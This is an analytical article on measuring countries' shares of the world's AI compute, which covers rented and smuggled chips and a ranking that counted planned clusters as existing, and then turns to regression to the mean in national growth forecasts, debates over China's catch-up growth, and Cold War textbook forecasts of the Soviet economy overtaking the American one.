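ChinaTalk estimates that the total is about an eighth of the world's compute, well over twice the share that Chinese companies own. Rented chips are the largest item, mostly because of projects in Southeast Asia, such as a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Rented chips are also among the hardest to count. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

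A companion article started instead from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also reached about 2.8 million. The two estimates were compared only after both were finished, which makes their agreement somewhat reassuring. But both have wide margins, and ChinaTalk is confident in its number only to within an order of magnitude.

A ranking by use must also avoid counting chips twice, so if it counts the million rented H100-equivalents as China's, it has to subtract them from Malaysia and the other countries where they are located. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances. A commenter on the article disagreed and thought rules on exporting Chinese users' data were the bigger obstacle.

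National totals based on ownership depend heavily on a few companies. Five American companies owned 63 percent of the world's compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total and nearly five times as much as all Chinese companies together. A change in one company's investment plans can therefore change the American share more than most governments' AI strategies could change their countries' shares.

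These companies also rent out much of what they own. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks ownership rather than use, and it notes that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they rely on. OpenAI, for example, gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. That makes little difference to the American total, because OpenAI is American too, but the same cloud companies also serve customers abroad. Epoch AI has since started to estimate separately how much compute each leading developer uses (*AI Chip Users Documentation*). Use is the better measure for predicting who will train the best models. A government worried about losing access in a crisis would care more about where the chips are and who controls them.

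### A ranking that counted plans as machines

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranked the United Arab Emirates second in the world for AI computing power, with 23.1 million H100-equivalents. It gave the United States 39.7 million, Saudi Arabia 7.2 million and China, in seventh place, 400,000. The top ten countries add up to about 79 million. Stanford HAI puts the whole world's capacity at the end of 2025 at 17.1 million, less than the ranking gives the Emirates alone.

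TRG took its figures from Epoch AI's cluster dataset, which lists both existing and planned clusters, and counted the planned ones as if they were already running. The dataset has four large entries for the Emirates, all marked "Planned": a campus in Abu Dhabi due in 2030 (20 million H100-equivalents), the second phase of a site called Stargate UAE (2.5 million), its first phase (250,000), and a cluster planned by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 (55,000). Together they come to 22.8 million, nearly all of TRG's total.

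It also counted some announcements more than once. According to the dataset's notes, Stargate UAE is part of the larger Abu Dhabi campus, and each phase builds on the one before. Adding the three entries together therefore counts the first phase three times.

Other countries' totals have the same flaw.

| Country | TRG's total (millions of H100-equivalents) | Large planned clusters in the dataset (millions) | Date of the largest plan |
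|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 | About 35 | 2030 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 22.8 | 2030 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.2 | 2031 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 | 2028 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2028 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2027 |

Half of the American total comes from one rumoured Meta campus, which the dataset marks as "Unlikely" and describes as having vague plans. South Korea's fourth place depends entirely on one planned site. Epoch AI also estimated the performance of many planned sites from their stated power supply and completion year, and called several of these estimates "very rough".

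TRG's own page lists just over 188,000 AI chips in the Emirates, which is hard to reconcile with 23.1 million H100-equivalents. Each chip would have to equal about 123 H100s, whereas Epoch AI counts an Nvidia GB200, a much newer chip, as about 2.5. The mismatch is probably because the largest planned campus has a stated power supply but no chip count.

China came seventh partly because less is known about its plans. The ranking compared other countries' plans for 2030 with something closer to China's known existing capacity. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using the same Epoch AI data, charted existing and planned clusters separately. They left China out of the chart of plans for lack of information and described its existing total as a lower bound. Pilz and colleagues, who counted only working clusters, gave the United States 850,000 H100-equivalents, about one forty-seventh of TRG's figure.

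A list of planned clusters could be useful if it were labeled as such. It would show which governments and companies have announced the most computing power, though not how much of it they will build.

### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved some there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the flow in two ways, from the chips leaving legal supply chains and from those appearing on China's grey market.

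Epoch AI added up the diverted exports alleged in indictments and press investigations and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000 unaccounted for are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

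Epoch AI then reduces the list's total because courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations and some of the chips may have gone elsewhere. The Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, so Epoch AI uses a range from half of the alleged $2.5 billion to all of it. It also increases the total to account for undetected smuggling. Its central estimate is that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 percent.

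A simplified calculation shows how much the total depends on the assumed detection rate. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 520,000. It rises to 1.3 million if they detect a tenth, and falls to about 160,000 if they detect 80 percent. Epoch AI's full model gives 530,000 at this end, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. There is little direct evidence for the detection rate, and Epoch AI relied partly on research into tax evasion, where the rate is about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33 percent.

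At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. For that year, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Middle values of about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each give roughly 120,000 chips. Epoch AI adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the sellers, and for 2025 it allows for much larger sellers during the months when Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China. The resulting estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

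Epoch AI's final figure averages random draws from the two models, with more weight on the export end. Averaging makes the result look more precise. The top of each model's interval is nine or ten times the bottom, but for the combined interval the ratio is only about five and a half. That narrowing would be justified if the two models' errors were independent, but both rely on press reports and their lists share some cases. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

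Agreement with other estimates is also weaker support than it seems. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is well inside Epoch AI's interval, but both groups drew on an earlier estimate for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk's middle estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public, and another large indictment could change these estimates again.

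Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on chips at the same price as in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents through one country. That fits Epoch AI's estimate, though it doesn't measure how many chips came by other routes.

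*No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. In Epoch AI's cluster data, 100,000 H100s need about 143 megawatts, and 100,000 GB200s, which count as 250,000 H100-equivalents, need about 240 megawatts. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.0 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's interval. The article appeared in December 2026, so its figure may include chips that arrived after Epoch AI's cut-off at the end of 2025.

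### What smuggling does to China's share

To turn these numbers into a share, we need China's other compute and the world total, which we can infer from Epoch AI's report on smuggling. According to the report, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents would be about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million. It also puts 660,000 at roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies about 22 million.

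| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's total | Share of 22 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 5% |
| 290,000 (bottom of the interval) | 1.5 million | 7% |
| 660,000 (middle estimate) | 1.9 million | 8% |
| 1.6 million (top of the interval) | 2.8 million | 13% |

China's share nearly doubles between the bottom and the top of the interval. The world total is the same in every row because Epoch AI's sales data already include the smuggled chips, and smuggling only moves them between countries. The row without smuggling matches Epoch AI's figure of "just over 5 percent" for Chinese ownership, and the customs estimate of about 10 percent lies inside the range.

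The 1.2 million is consistent with ChinaTalk's figures of 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally and about 700,000 made by Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker. ChinaTalk also counts about 200,000 from smaller Chinese makers that Epoch AI doesn't track, and including them would raise each share by about one percentage point.

The world total is less certain, since "roughly 3 percent" could mean anything from 19 to 26 million. Stanford HAI gives a lower figure of 17.1 million, also from Epoch AI, probably because data for the last quarter of 2025 were incomplete when Stanford took them. Its chart shows an increase of only about half a million in that quarter, compared with 3.9 million in the quarter before, although Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 22 percent in roughly the same period. Dividing China's 1.9 million by 17.1 million would give a share of 11 percent instead of 8.

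None of these shares includes rented chips. Adding ChinaTalk's figure of one million to the middle estimate would raise China's share of the world's compute, measured by use, to about 13 percent. Grunewald concludes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. China is far behind the United States on all of these figures, so the uncertainty is much more about the size of the American lead than about whether it exists.

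Counts in H100-equivalents are also uncertain because the unit measures peak speed on paper, which Chinese chips may not reach in practice. Some smuggled chips may be idle because Nvidia would not repair large clusters of them. The Chinese government's own figure is hard to convert to H100-equivalents. A commenter on ChinaTalk's article cited a speech in which an official put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). That is about 1.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit operations and about 0.8 million if 8-bit, but the commenter didn't specify which.

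Counting in H100-equivalents can also understate a country's computing power. China bought nearly 1.5 million H20 chips before the ban in 2025, and they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because their arithmetic is slow. But they move data in and out of memory very quickly, and ChinaTalk considers them arguably better than the H100 for running trained models. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that purpose, China's legal and home-made compute would roughly double, from 1.2 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, though other countries' chips would need the same reassessment.

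Epoch AI introduced an index in November 2026 that accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by that index, while ordinary 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

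## Does rapid national growth last?

Even an accurate count of chips gives a country's position on only one date. Predicting who will lead in 2035 also requires an assumption about how fast each country's count will grow, and people usually assume that recent growth will continue. Records of AI clusters begin in 2019, which is too recent to test that assumption. Records of national income go back to the 1950s for most countries, and they show that a country's income seldom grows unusually fast for more than a decade or two.

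In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), development economist Lant Pritchett and former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers made the best-known case against extrapolating rapid growth. "Asiaphoria" was their term for the belief that China and India would keep growing fast enough to pull the world economy towards Asia. They expected both countries to slow down a great deal, mainly because fast-growing countries usually do.

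They were describing regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high or low values to be followed by values closer to the average. Ho and Mauro (2015) trace the idea to the English statistician Francis Galton, who showed in the 1880s that tall fathers tend to have children shorter than themselves. A very tall man usually owes his height partly to genes, which he passes on, and partly to luck, which he doesn't. Likewise, if a country's fast decade comes partly from lasting causes and partly from luck, its next decade will probably be slower, even if nothing goes wrong.

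### How much growth carries over

Pritchett and Summers calculated inflation-adjusted growth in GDP per head for up to 142 countries in each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s. They then correlated countries' growth in one decade with their growth in later ones.

| Starting decade | Correlation with the next decade | Two decades later | Three decades later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 0.08 | – |
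| 1960s | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 1970s | 0.34 | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| 1980s | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| 1990s | 0.24 | – | – |

Countries' growth in one decade accounts for 6 to 13 percent of the variation in their growth in the next, as measured by R-squared, the square of the correlation. Knowing every country's growth in the 1990s would therefore have made a forecaster's errors for the 2000s only about 3 percent smaller than guessing the world average for every country. For the most strongly correlated pair of neighbouring decades, the improvement is about 7 percent.

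Extrapolating a country's past growth rate is less accurate than guessing the average rate for every country. If growth rates are equally spread out in both decades and the correlation between the decades is r, the average squared error from extrapolating is 2(1 − r) times the average squared error from guessing the average. At r = 0.3 that ratio is 1.4, so the typical error is about 18 percent larger. Extrapolation is more accurate only when the correlation is above 0.5, and every correlation in the table is well below that.

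A single decade can contain an unusual boom or recession, so Pritchett and Summers repeated the analysis with 20-year periods. The correlations between neighbouring periods were 0.26, 0.46 and 0.33, a little higher on average than for decades but still low. Growth in 1950–70 had almost no correlation with growth in 1990–2010 (0.05).

*Good Policy or Good Luck?* (Easterly, Kremer and colleagues, 1993) found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between countries' growth in one decade and the next. Economists at the time mostly explained growth by countries' characteristics, such as schooling, investment and economic policy. But these characteristics have correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 from decade to decade, so they change too little to explain why growth changes so much.

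Bad data could also make growth look less persistent than it is. If statisticians overestimated a country's GDP in 1970, its growth would look too fast before that year and too slow afterwards. Easterly and colleagues therefore left a gap of one or more years between the periods they compared, so that no single GDP figure affected both. Persistence stayed the same or fell. Much of the little persistence they found came from Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana. Without these five, the correlation between growth in 1960–73 and in 1974–88 halves.

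Part of the luck came from world prices. In the 1980s, a country whose export prices improved relative to its import prices by the equivalent of 1 percent of GDP a year grew about 0.85 percentage points faster. Such shocks explained less of the variation in growth than policy differences did in the 1970s, but more in the 1980s.

### From one decade's growth to a forecast

Pritchett and Summers turned these patterns into a forecasting equation:

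growth next decade = a + b × growth this decade + c × ln(income per head)

They estimated a, b and c from past data. The last term, which uses the natural logarithm of income, allows poorer countries to grow at a different speed from richer ones. The persistence coefficient, b, is the share of a country's above-average growth expected to remain in the next period. It would be 1 if all of that growth remained, as extrapolation assumes, and 0 if past growth were as useless for prediction as past coin tosses, a comparison from the Lowy Institute's *Why Larry Summers might be wrong about China's growth*. Most estimates of b were between 0.2 and 0.33.

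Suppose a country grows by 8 percent a year, six points above the average of 2 percent. With a coefficient of 0.3, 1.8 of those points remain in the next decade, so the forecast is 3.8 percent a year. Applying the coefficient again gives about 2.5 percent for the decade after that.

China can be put through the simplest version of the equation, which leaves out income. In percentages, it is:

growth next decade = 2.3 + 0.205 × growth this decade

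China's GDP per head grew by 9.74 percent a year from 2000 to 2010, so the forecast is 2.3 + 0.205 × 9.74, or 4.3 percent. Putting 4.3 back into the equation gives 3.2 percent for the following decade. With United Nations population projections, these rates take China's GDP from $8.9 trillion in 2013 to about $19 trillion in 2033. The version that includes income gives growth of 5.0 percent, then 3.3 percent, and a 2033 GDP of $21 trillion. A third version, estimated on 20-year periods, gives $20 trillion.

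Forecasts of China's and India's GDP in 2033 depend far more on whether they extrapolate past growth or assume regression to the mean than on any detail of either economy. If China's growth had continued at 9.74 percent a year, its GDP in 2033 would be $60 trillion. For the two countries together, the projected gains are $42 trillion larger with extrapolation than with regression. They produced about 15 percent of the world's output in 2013. If the rest of the world grows at 2 percent a year, their share in 2033 is 42 percent with extrapolation and 21 percent with regression.

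Official forecasts at the time came closer to extrapolating past growth. The OECD expected GDP per head to grow by 6.6 percent a year in China and 6.7 percent in India from 2011 to 2030. Pritchett and Summers found that the IMF's forecasts for 185 countries implied a persistence coefficient of 0.48, compared with a historical figure of about 0.26 over similar periods. Ho and Mauro found that economists' long-term growth forecasts tend to be too optimistic.

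### What had happened by 2023

The forecasts for 2023 can now be checked. Pritchett and Summers gave their figures in 2013 dollars at 2013 exchange rates, so a comparable figure for China's GDP in 2023 starts from the $8.9 trillion of 2013 and adds only real growth. China's official statistics put that growth at about 5.9 percent a year over the decade, which gives $15.9 trillion, compared with the $18.3 trillion that Pritchett and Summers calculated for growth of 7 percent. China's GDP at 2023 prices and exchange rates was about $18 trillion, but that figure isn't comparable because it also reflects changes in prices and the exchange rate. India's official growth rate was also about 5.9 percent, but its population grew faster, so its income per head rose more slowly.

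| Assumption | China: growth per head | China: GDP in 2023 (trillions of 2013 dollars) | India: growth per head | India: GDP in 2023 (trillions of 2013 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2000–2010 continues | 9.7% | 23.6 | 6.0% | 3.5 |
| Growth of 7 percent | 7.0% | 18.3 | 7.0% | 3.8 |
| Regression to the mean, with income term | 5.0% | 15.2 | 4.2% | 3.0 |
| Immediate fall to 2 percent | 2.0% | 11.4 | 2.0% | 2.4 |
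| Approximate outcome | 5.6% | 15.9 | 4.8% | 3.1 |

The regression forecast was the closest for both countries, though slightly too low. For China it was about 4 percent below the outcome, while the forecast based on continued growth was nearly 50 percent above.

China's record is good evidence against extrapolating past growth, but weaker evidence for the exact regression equation. Its GDP per head grew by about 6.2 percent a year until 2019 and by about 4.7 percent a year from 2020 to 2023, so without the pandemic the outcome might have been roughly midway between the regression forecast and the 7 percent scenario. But some economists suspect that China's official figures overstate its growth. If the overstatement is one percentage point a year, income per head grew by about 4.6 percent a year, slightly less than the equation predicted.

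Other versions of the equation did worse. Pritchett and Summers let persistence vary with a country's size and found, in data that excluded China and India, that growth was less persistent in larger countries. This version predicted growth of only about 3 percent for China. Another version treated booms and slumps separately. Growth above the average had a coefficient of 0.44 and growth below it had one of 0.07, so booms lasted longer than slumps, but this version still predicted roughly 5 percent for China and 3.8 percent for India. Both countries grew faster than all of these forecasts.

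Regression to the mean predicts growth better over the next decade than over the next two or three years. Over shorter periods, forecasts that assume more persistence can be accurate. In October 2013 the IMF forecast that China's GDP per head would grow by 6.5 percent a year from 2014 to 2018, and it grew by about 6.4 percent a year according to official figures. For India the IMF forecast 5.1 percent, and the outcome was about 6.1 percent.

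The forecast for 2033 now looks too low. China's economy would need to grow only about 2.4 percent a year from 2023 to reach $20 trillion, and it officially grew 5 percent in 2024. It would need to grow about 14 percent a year to reach $60 trillion.

### Why rich countries stay rich

A country's income relative to others is far more stable than its growth rate. Easterly and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between countries' GDP per head in 1960 and in 1988. Among 28 countries with longer records, the rank correlation between 1870 and 1988 was 0.82.

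Large income gaps close slowly, partly because of arithmetic. Income per head in the United States was 17 times India's in 1950, according to *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021). If a country grows 2.5 percentage points a year faster than another for a decade, its income relative to the other's rises by only about 28 percent. At that pace, closing a 17-fold gap takes about 115 years, and few countries keep up such a lead for even thirty years.

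Rich countries also became rich slowly. Pritchett and Summers give Denmark as an example. They extrapolated its income per head before the First World War, $3,891 in 1990 prices, to 2010 using its growth rate of 1.9 percent a year from 1890 to 1916. This gave $23,212, and the actual figure was $23,513. The match is less exact than it looks, because the text dates the starting income to 1910 while the formula counts 94 years from 1916. Applying the same growth rate over the full century from 1910 gives about $26,000, which is 11 percent too high but still close for a forecast made from such old data.

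Extrapolation worked for Denmark because its growth was already close to the world average of about 2 percent. Regression to the mean would have predicted nearly the same path. The two methods give different forecasts only for countries that are growing unusually fast or slowly, which are the ones forecasters find most interesting.

Rich countries differ from poor ones mostly in how often and how badly their economies shrink. The richest group in Pritchett and Summers' data grew in 84 percent of years, by an average of 3.9 percent, and shrank by an average of 2.3 percent in the others. Countries with incomes between $2,000 and $5,000 averaged faster growth in the years they grew, at 5.4 percent, but they grew in only 66 percent of years and shrank by an average of 4.8 percent in the rest. Averaged over all years, the rich group grew by about 2.9 percent a year and the poorer group by about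 1.9 percent.

Easterly and colleagues considered two explanations for why countries' characteristics persist while their growth doesn't. In one, characteristics determine growth itself, so each country's growth in a decade is the world average plus a permanent national difference plus luck. The persistence coefficient equals the variance of the permanent differences divided by the total variance, so a coefficient of one third means that the variance of luck is twice that of the permanent differences. Luck partly averages out over time, but even over thirty years, the permanent differences would explain only 60 percent of the variation in growth.

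In the other explanation, characteristics determine how close a country gets to the richest countries, and worldwide technical progress determines growth in the long run. Suppose a country closes a fixed fraction, λ, of its technological gap with the leaders each year, while the leaders advance at a rate g. It eventually settles at a constant fraction of their level:

country's level / leaders' level = λ / (g + λ)

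If g and λ are both 2 percent, the country settles at half the leaders' level and grows at 2 percent, as they do. If it then permanently improves its schools and opens its markets, and λ rises to 8 percent, it will end up at 80 percent of the leaders' level. It grows at 8 percent at first, but growth slows as the gap narrows, averaging about 5.2 percent in the first decade and 3.0 percent in the second. Growth eventually returns to 2 percent, though the country keeps its higher relative income. About 30 percent of its growth above the leaders' rate carries over from the first decade to the second, which is close to the historical coefficient, even though this example involves no luck.

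Easterly and colleagues found some support for this second explanation by comparing regions within the same country. Such regions should be similarly close to their final levels, so their growth rates should show little persistence. Among American states, the correlation between one decade's growth and the next fell to zero between the 1960s and 1970s and then became negative. It was also negative among Chinese and Colombian provinces. Easterly and colleagues call this evidence consistent with the explanation but far from decisive.

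### The case for catch-up growth

Many economists thought Pritchett and Summers had underestimated how much China still had to gain from copying richer countries. Paul Hubbard, an economist on leave from the Australian Treasury, argued on East Asia Forum that their method misses structural breaks. A forecaster who used it in the 1970s would have missed the effects of China's market reforms. Hubbard estimated that, with its current institutions, China could reach two-thirds of American productivity, so it had room to keep growing quickly. He also called Denmark a misleading example, because it was already rich in 1910.

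The criticism of the Denmark example misses its point, as a reader replied under the article. Denmark shows when extrapolation works, and Pritchett and Summers never suggested that China would grow like Denmark. Hubbard is right that a regression forecast made in the 1970s would have missed China's reforms, but extrapolation would have missed them too. He also predicted that Chinese growth would not settle at 2 to 3 percent any time soon, and so far it hasn't. That is compatible with the regression forecast, which had China growing at 5 percent in the first decade.

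In *Perisperity versus Asiaphoria*, written for a Chinese government-sponsored forum, Liu (2017) raised the more technical objection that the persistence coefficient measures whether differences in growth between countries last, which has little to do with whether a particular country can keep growing quickly. He did not defend the forecasts of continued growth. His objection has some force, since a coefficient of 0.3 is an average across countries and a poor country with good policies may do better. But a forecaster needs a reason to think a given country is the exception, and most fast-growing countries have seemed exceptional at the time.

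Justin Yifu Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank, offered such a reason. A poor country can borrow technology and industries that rich countries had to invent, which is cheaper and less risky. *Advantage of being a latecomer* (Lin, 2013) cites a finding that 13 economies used this advantage to grow by at least 7 percent a year for 25 years or more. Pritchett and Summers, in contrast, found 28 episodes in which a country's income per head grew by more than 6 percent a year. The median episode lasted nine years, and median growth afterwards was 2.1 percent.

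These findings conflict less than they appear to. Lin's figure is for total GDP, so a country whose population grows by 2 percent a year qualifies with growth of about 5 percent per head. Thirteen economies is also a small share of those that might have qualified, and nobody could have listed them in advance. Pritchett and Summers' method exaggerates how abruptly booms end. It usually counts a boom as over only when growth falls by at least three percentage points, so a slowdown from 8 percent to 6 usually isn't counted. It also ignores episodes shorter than eight years, which partly explains the median of nine.

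China has so far grown more slowly than Lin forecast. Around the time Xi Jinping took power, Knowledge at Wharton reported Lin's view that China could grow by 8 percent a year for another 20 years if it continued the right reforms. Growth averaged about 6.2 percent in the first ten. In a 2022 book chapter, excerpted in The East is Read's *Justin Yifu Lin on how China can grow*, he forecast growth of about 6 percent a year for 2021–35 and 4 percent for 2036–50. Official growth from 2021 to 2024 averaged about 5.4 percent. Lin describes his forecasts as potential growth, so lower actual growth doesn't strictly refute them. His later forecast also has growth slowing over time, as catch-up theory implies it should.

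Pessimists have also made poor forecasts. The economist Brad DeLong admitted in Equitable Growth's *In Which I Once Again Bet on a Substantial Growth Slowdown* that he had been wrong about China four times in a row, then made the same bet again. Pritchett and Summers were more careful, writing that they were much surer that growth would slow than of how, why or when.

### Poorer countries start to catch up

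Pritchett and Summers' growth data end in 2010, and several economists have since found that growth patterns changed in the 1990s. Poor countries had long not grown faster than rich ones on average, but Patel and colleagues, using data up to 2019, found that they have done so since the mid-1990s. The ratio of American to Indian income per head rose from 17 in 1950 to nearly 30 in 1990, then fell to 9 by 2017. Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, found that incomes were diverging by 0.5 percent a year in 1985–95 and converging by 0.7 percent a year in 2005–15.

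Convergence raises the average that poorer countries' growth regresses to, but it is too slow to sustain growth like China's. Patel and colleagues estimate that the average developing country would take about 170 years to close half the gap with its long-run income. By their estimate, a country with a tenth of another's income grows about 0.9 percentage points faster each year. China's growth in the 2000s was more than seven points above the world average. Pritchett and Summers' equation already allows for some catch-up through its income term, which added 1.5 points to China's forecast and 2.0 points to India's in their most recent data.

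Poorer countries' lead in growth also shrank after 2010. In Patel and colleagues' data, middle-income countries grew by 4.7 percent a year in the 2000s, 2.9 points faster than rich countries, but their lead was only 0.6 points in the 2010s. The lead of low-income countries fell from 1.5 points to about 0.65. Countries can move between income groups from one decade to the next, so this isn't a direct test of whether a country's rapid growth lasts. Still, about a fifth of the middle-income lead and two-fifths of the low-income lead remained, which is close to what we would expect from the older data.

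Patel and colleagues also measured the persistence of growth directly, though from year to year rather than decade to decade. Persistence was low for rich and poor countries and highest for middle-income ones, which contradicts the idea of a "middle-income trap", in which countries stall after escaping poverty. Much of the improvement came from avoiding disasters. Over the 1980s, 42 percent of low-income countries became poorer, compared with 16 percent over the 2010s.

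Other variables help a little with forecasting. *Optimizing Economic Complexity* (2025) examined growth in 1999–2009 and 2009–2019. A country's initial income explained 9 percent of the variation in growth, and adding the complexity of its exports raised that to 23 percent. These figures measure how well a formula fits past data, and a forecast would probably do worse.

Kremer and colleagues found that in 1985, a political rights score one standard deviation higher predicted growth about 0.6 percentage points faster over the next decade. For 2005–15, the score predicted almost nothing. Most of the other policies and institutions that economists used in the 1990s to explain growth also lost much of their predictive power. This may be because bad institutions became rarer and so mattered less, or because the original studies had found patterns that were partly chance. Either explanation would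 be a reason to doubt that a readiness index built from such indicators will predict growth.

Economists still disagree about whether convergence has begun. *Converging to Converge?*, a comment on Kremer and colleagues' paper, attributes their results to the lack of country fixed effects, statistical terms that give each country its own permanent income level. Adding them changes the question from whether poor countries catch up with rich ones to whether countries return to their own usual level. Kremer and colleagues object that this removes the differences they want to study. An earlier survey, quoted by the Center for Global Development, also found no progress in closing the gap between countries. Kremer and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the survey's fixed starting point of 1960, since decades of divergence can hide a recent change.

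Kremer and colleagues warn against extrapolating the recent convergence, which they say could be a blip. It has lasted about 25 years, after centuries of divergence.

### A range instead of a number

The $20 trillion forecast for China's GDP in 2033 has a wide margin of error. Pritchett and Summers forecast growth per head of 3.9 percent a year over the 20 years, with a standard error of 1.6 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 90 percent interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.5 percent a year, which puts GDP in 2033 between $12 trillion and $33 trillion. Growth of 5 percent a year after 2023 would give about $26 trillion, well inside that range. The true range may be wider, because wars, crises and political upheavals can cause larger slowdowns than a bell curve allows.

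Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, built a model that produces ranges for many countries at once. They used up to 118 years of data on 113 countries and averaged out ups and downs shorter than about 15 years. In their model, each country's income follows a common world trend plus its own deviation, which takes 78 to 502 years to halve, depending on the country. If countries kept moving between income groups at their post-1960 rates, one that starts in the poorest quarter would have more than a 75 percent chance of still being in the poorer half 280 years later.

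Growth over several decades varied widely within countries, including rich ones. Forecasts based on data from all 113 countries together had narrower ranges than forecasts based on each country's own history, which supports Pritchett and Summers' advice to give heavy weight to other countries' experience. Even so, Müller and colleagues found that forecasts of countries' incomes a century ahead were extremely uncertain.

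## Have earlier forecasts of national technological leadership come true?

Several forecasts of China's rise came true or proved too cautious, but the two most famous forecasts, that the Soviet Union and then Japan would overtake the United States, were wrong. In all three cases, forecasters mostly extrapolated the country's recent growth.

### The Soviet economy in American textbooks

The Soviet economy grew quickly in the 1950s. Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, recounts that the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, warned a congressional committee in 1959 that if Soviet industry kept growing by 8 or 9 percent a year, the gap between the Soviet and American economies would be dangerously narrow by 1970. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, went further and predicted that his country would pass the United States in output per head by about 1970.

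Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, the leading textbook of the time, taught students the same idea. The seven editions published from 1961 to 1980 sold about 2.3 million copies, according to Club Troppo's *Samuelson's Progress 1948* (2009). Samuelson put Soviet output at about half of American output and charted a range of future growth paths for each country, showing where they crossed. Levy and Peart (2006), in *The fragility of a discipline when a model has monopoly status*, read the crossing dates off his charts for three editions, and Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010) gives the dates for the 1980 edition.

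| Edition | Overtaking year if American growth is slow | Overtaking year if American growth is fast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1984 | 1997 | 23 to 36 |
| 1967 | 1977 | 1995 | 10 to 28 |
| 1970 | 1988 | 2005 | 18 to 35 |
| 1980 | 2002 | 2012 | 22 to 32 |

Popular accounts of this table contain two mistakes. Marginal Revolution says that Samuelson always pushed the date further into the future, but in 1967 he brought it closer. It also calls 1997 the latest date in the 1961 forecast, but both dates in each row assume the fastest Soviet growth Samuelson thought plausible. Slower growth would have meant a later date or none at all. He was showing that the Soviet Union might overtake the United States under favourable assumptions.

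His treatment of the evidence is harder to defend. The 1967 chart still started in 1960, and Samuelson conceded in a note beside it that American growth since then had been at the top of its range, while Soviet growth might have been at the bottom. Yet his dates for the Soviet economy overtaking the American one still assumed that Soviet growth would be at the top. He blamed the Soviet shortfall on bad weather, poor harvests and a shorter working week, and he cited the weather and the working week again in the 1970 edition.

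To overtake the American economy by 1984, one of the forecast dates, the Soviet economy had to grow about 3 percentage points a year faster. The CIA estimated in 1970 that Soviet output had risen from 48 percent of American output in 1961 to 51 percent in 1969, which means it grew less than 0.8 points a year faster. At that pace, the Soviet Union would have drawn level in the late 2050s.

Campbell McConnell's rival textbook was even less consistent. In 1963 it put Soviet output at half of American output and growing two to three times as fast, yet the 1990 edition still put it at half. Had the United States grown by 3 percent a year and the Soviet Union by 6, the Soviet economy would have been larger by 1990. Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found the same contradiction in textbooks from 1960 to 1980.

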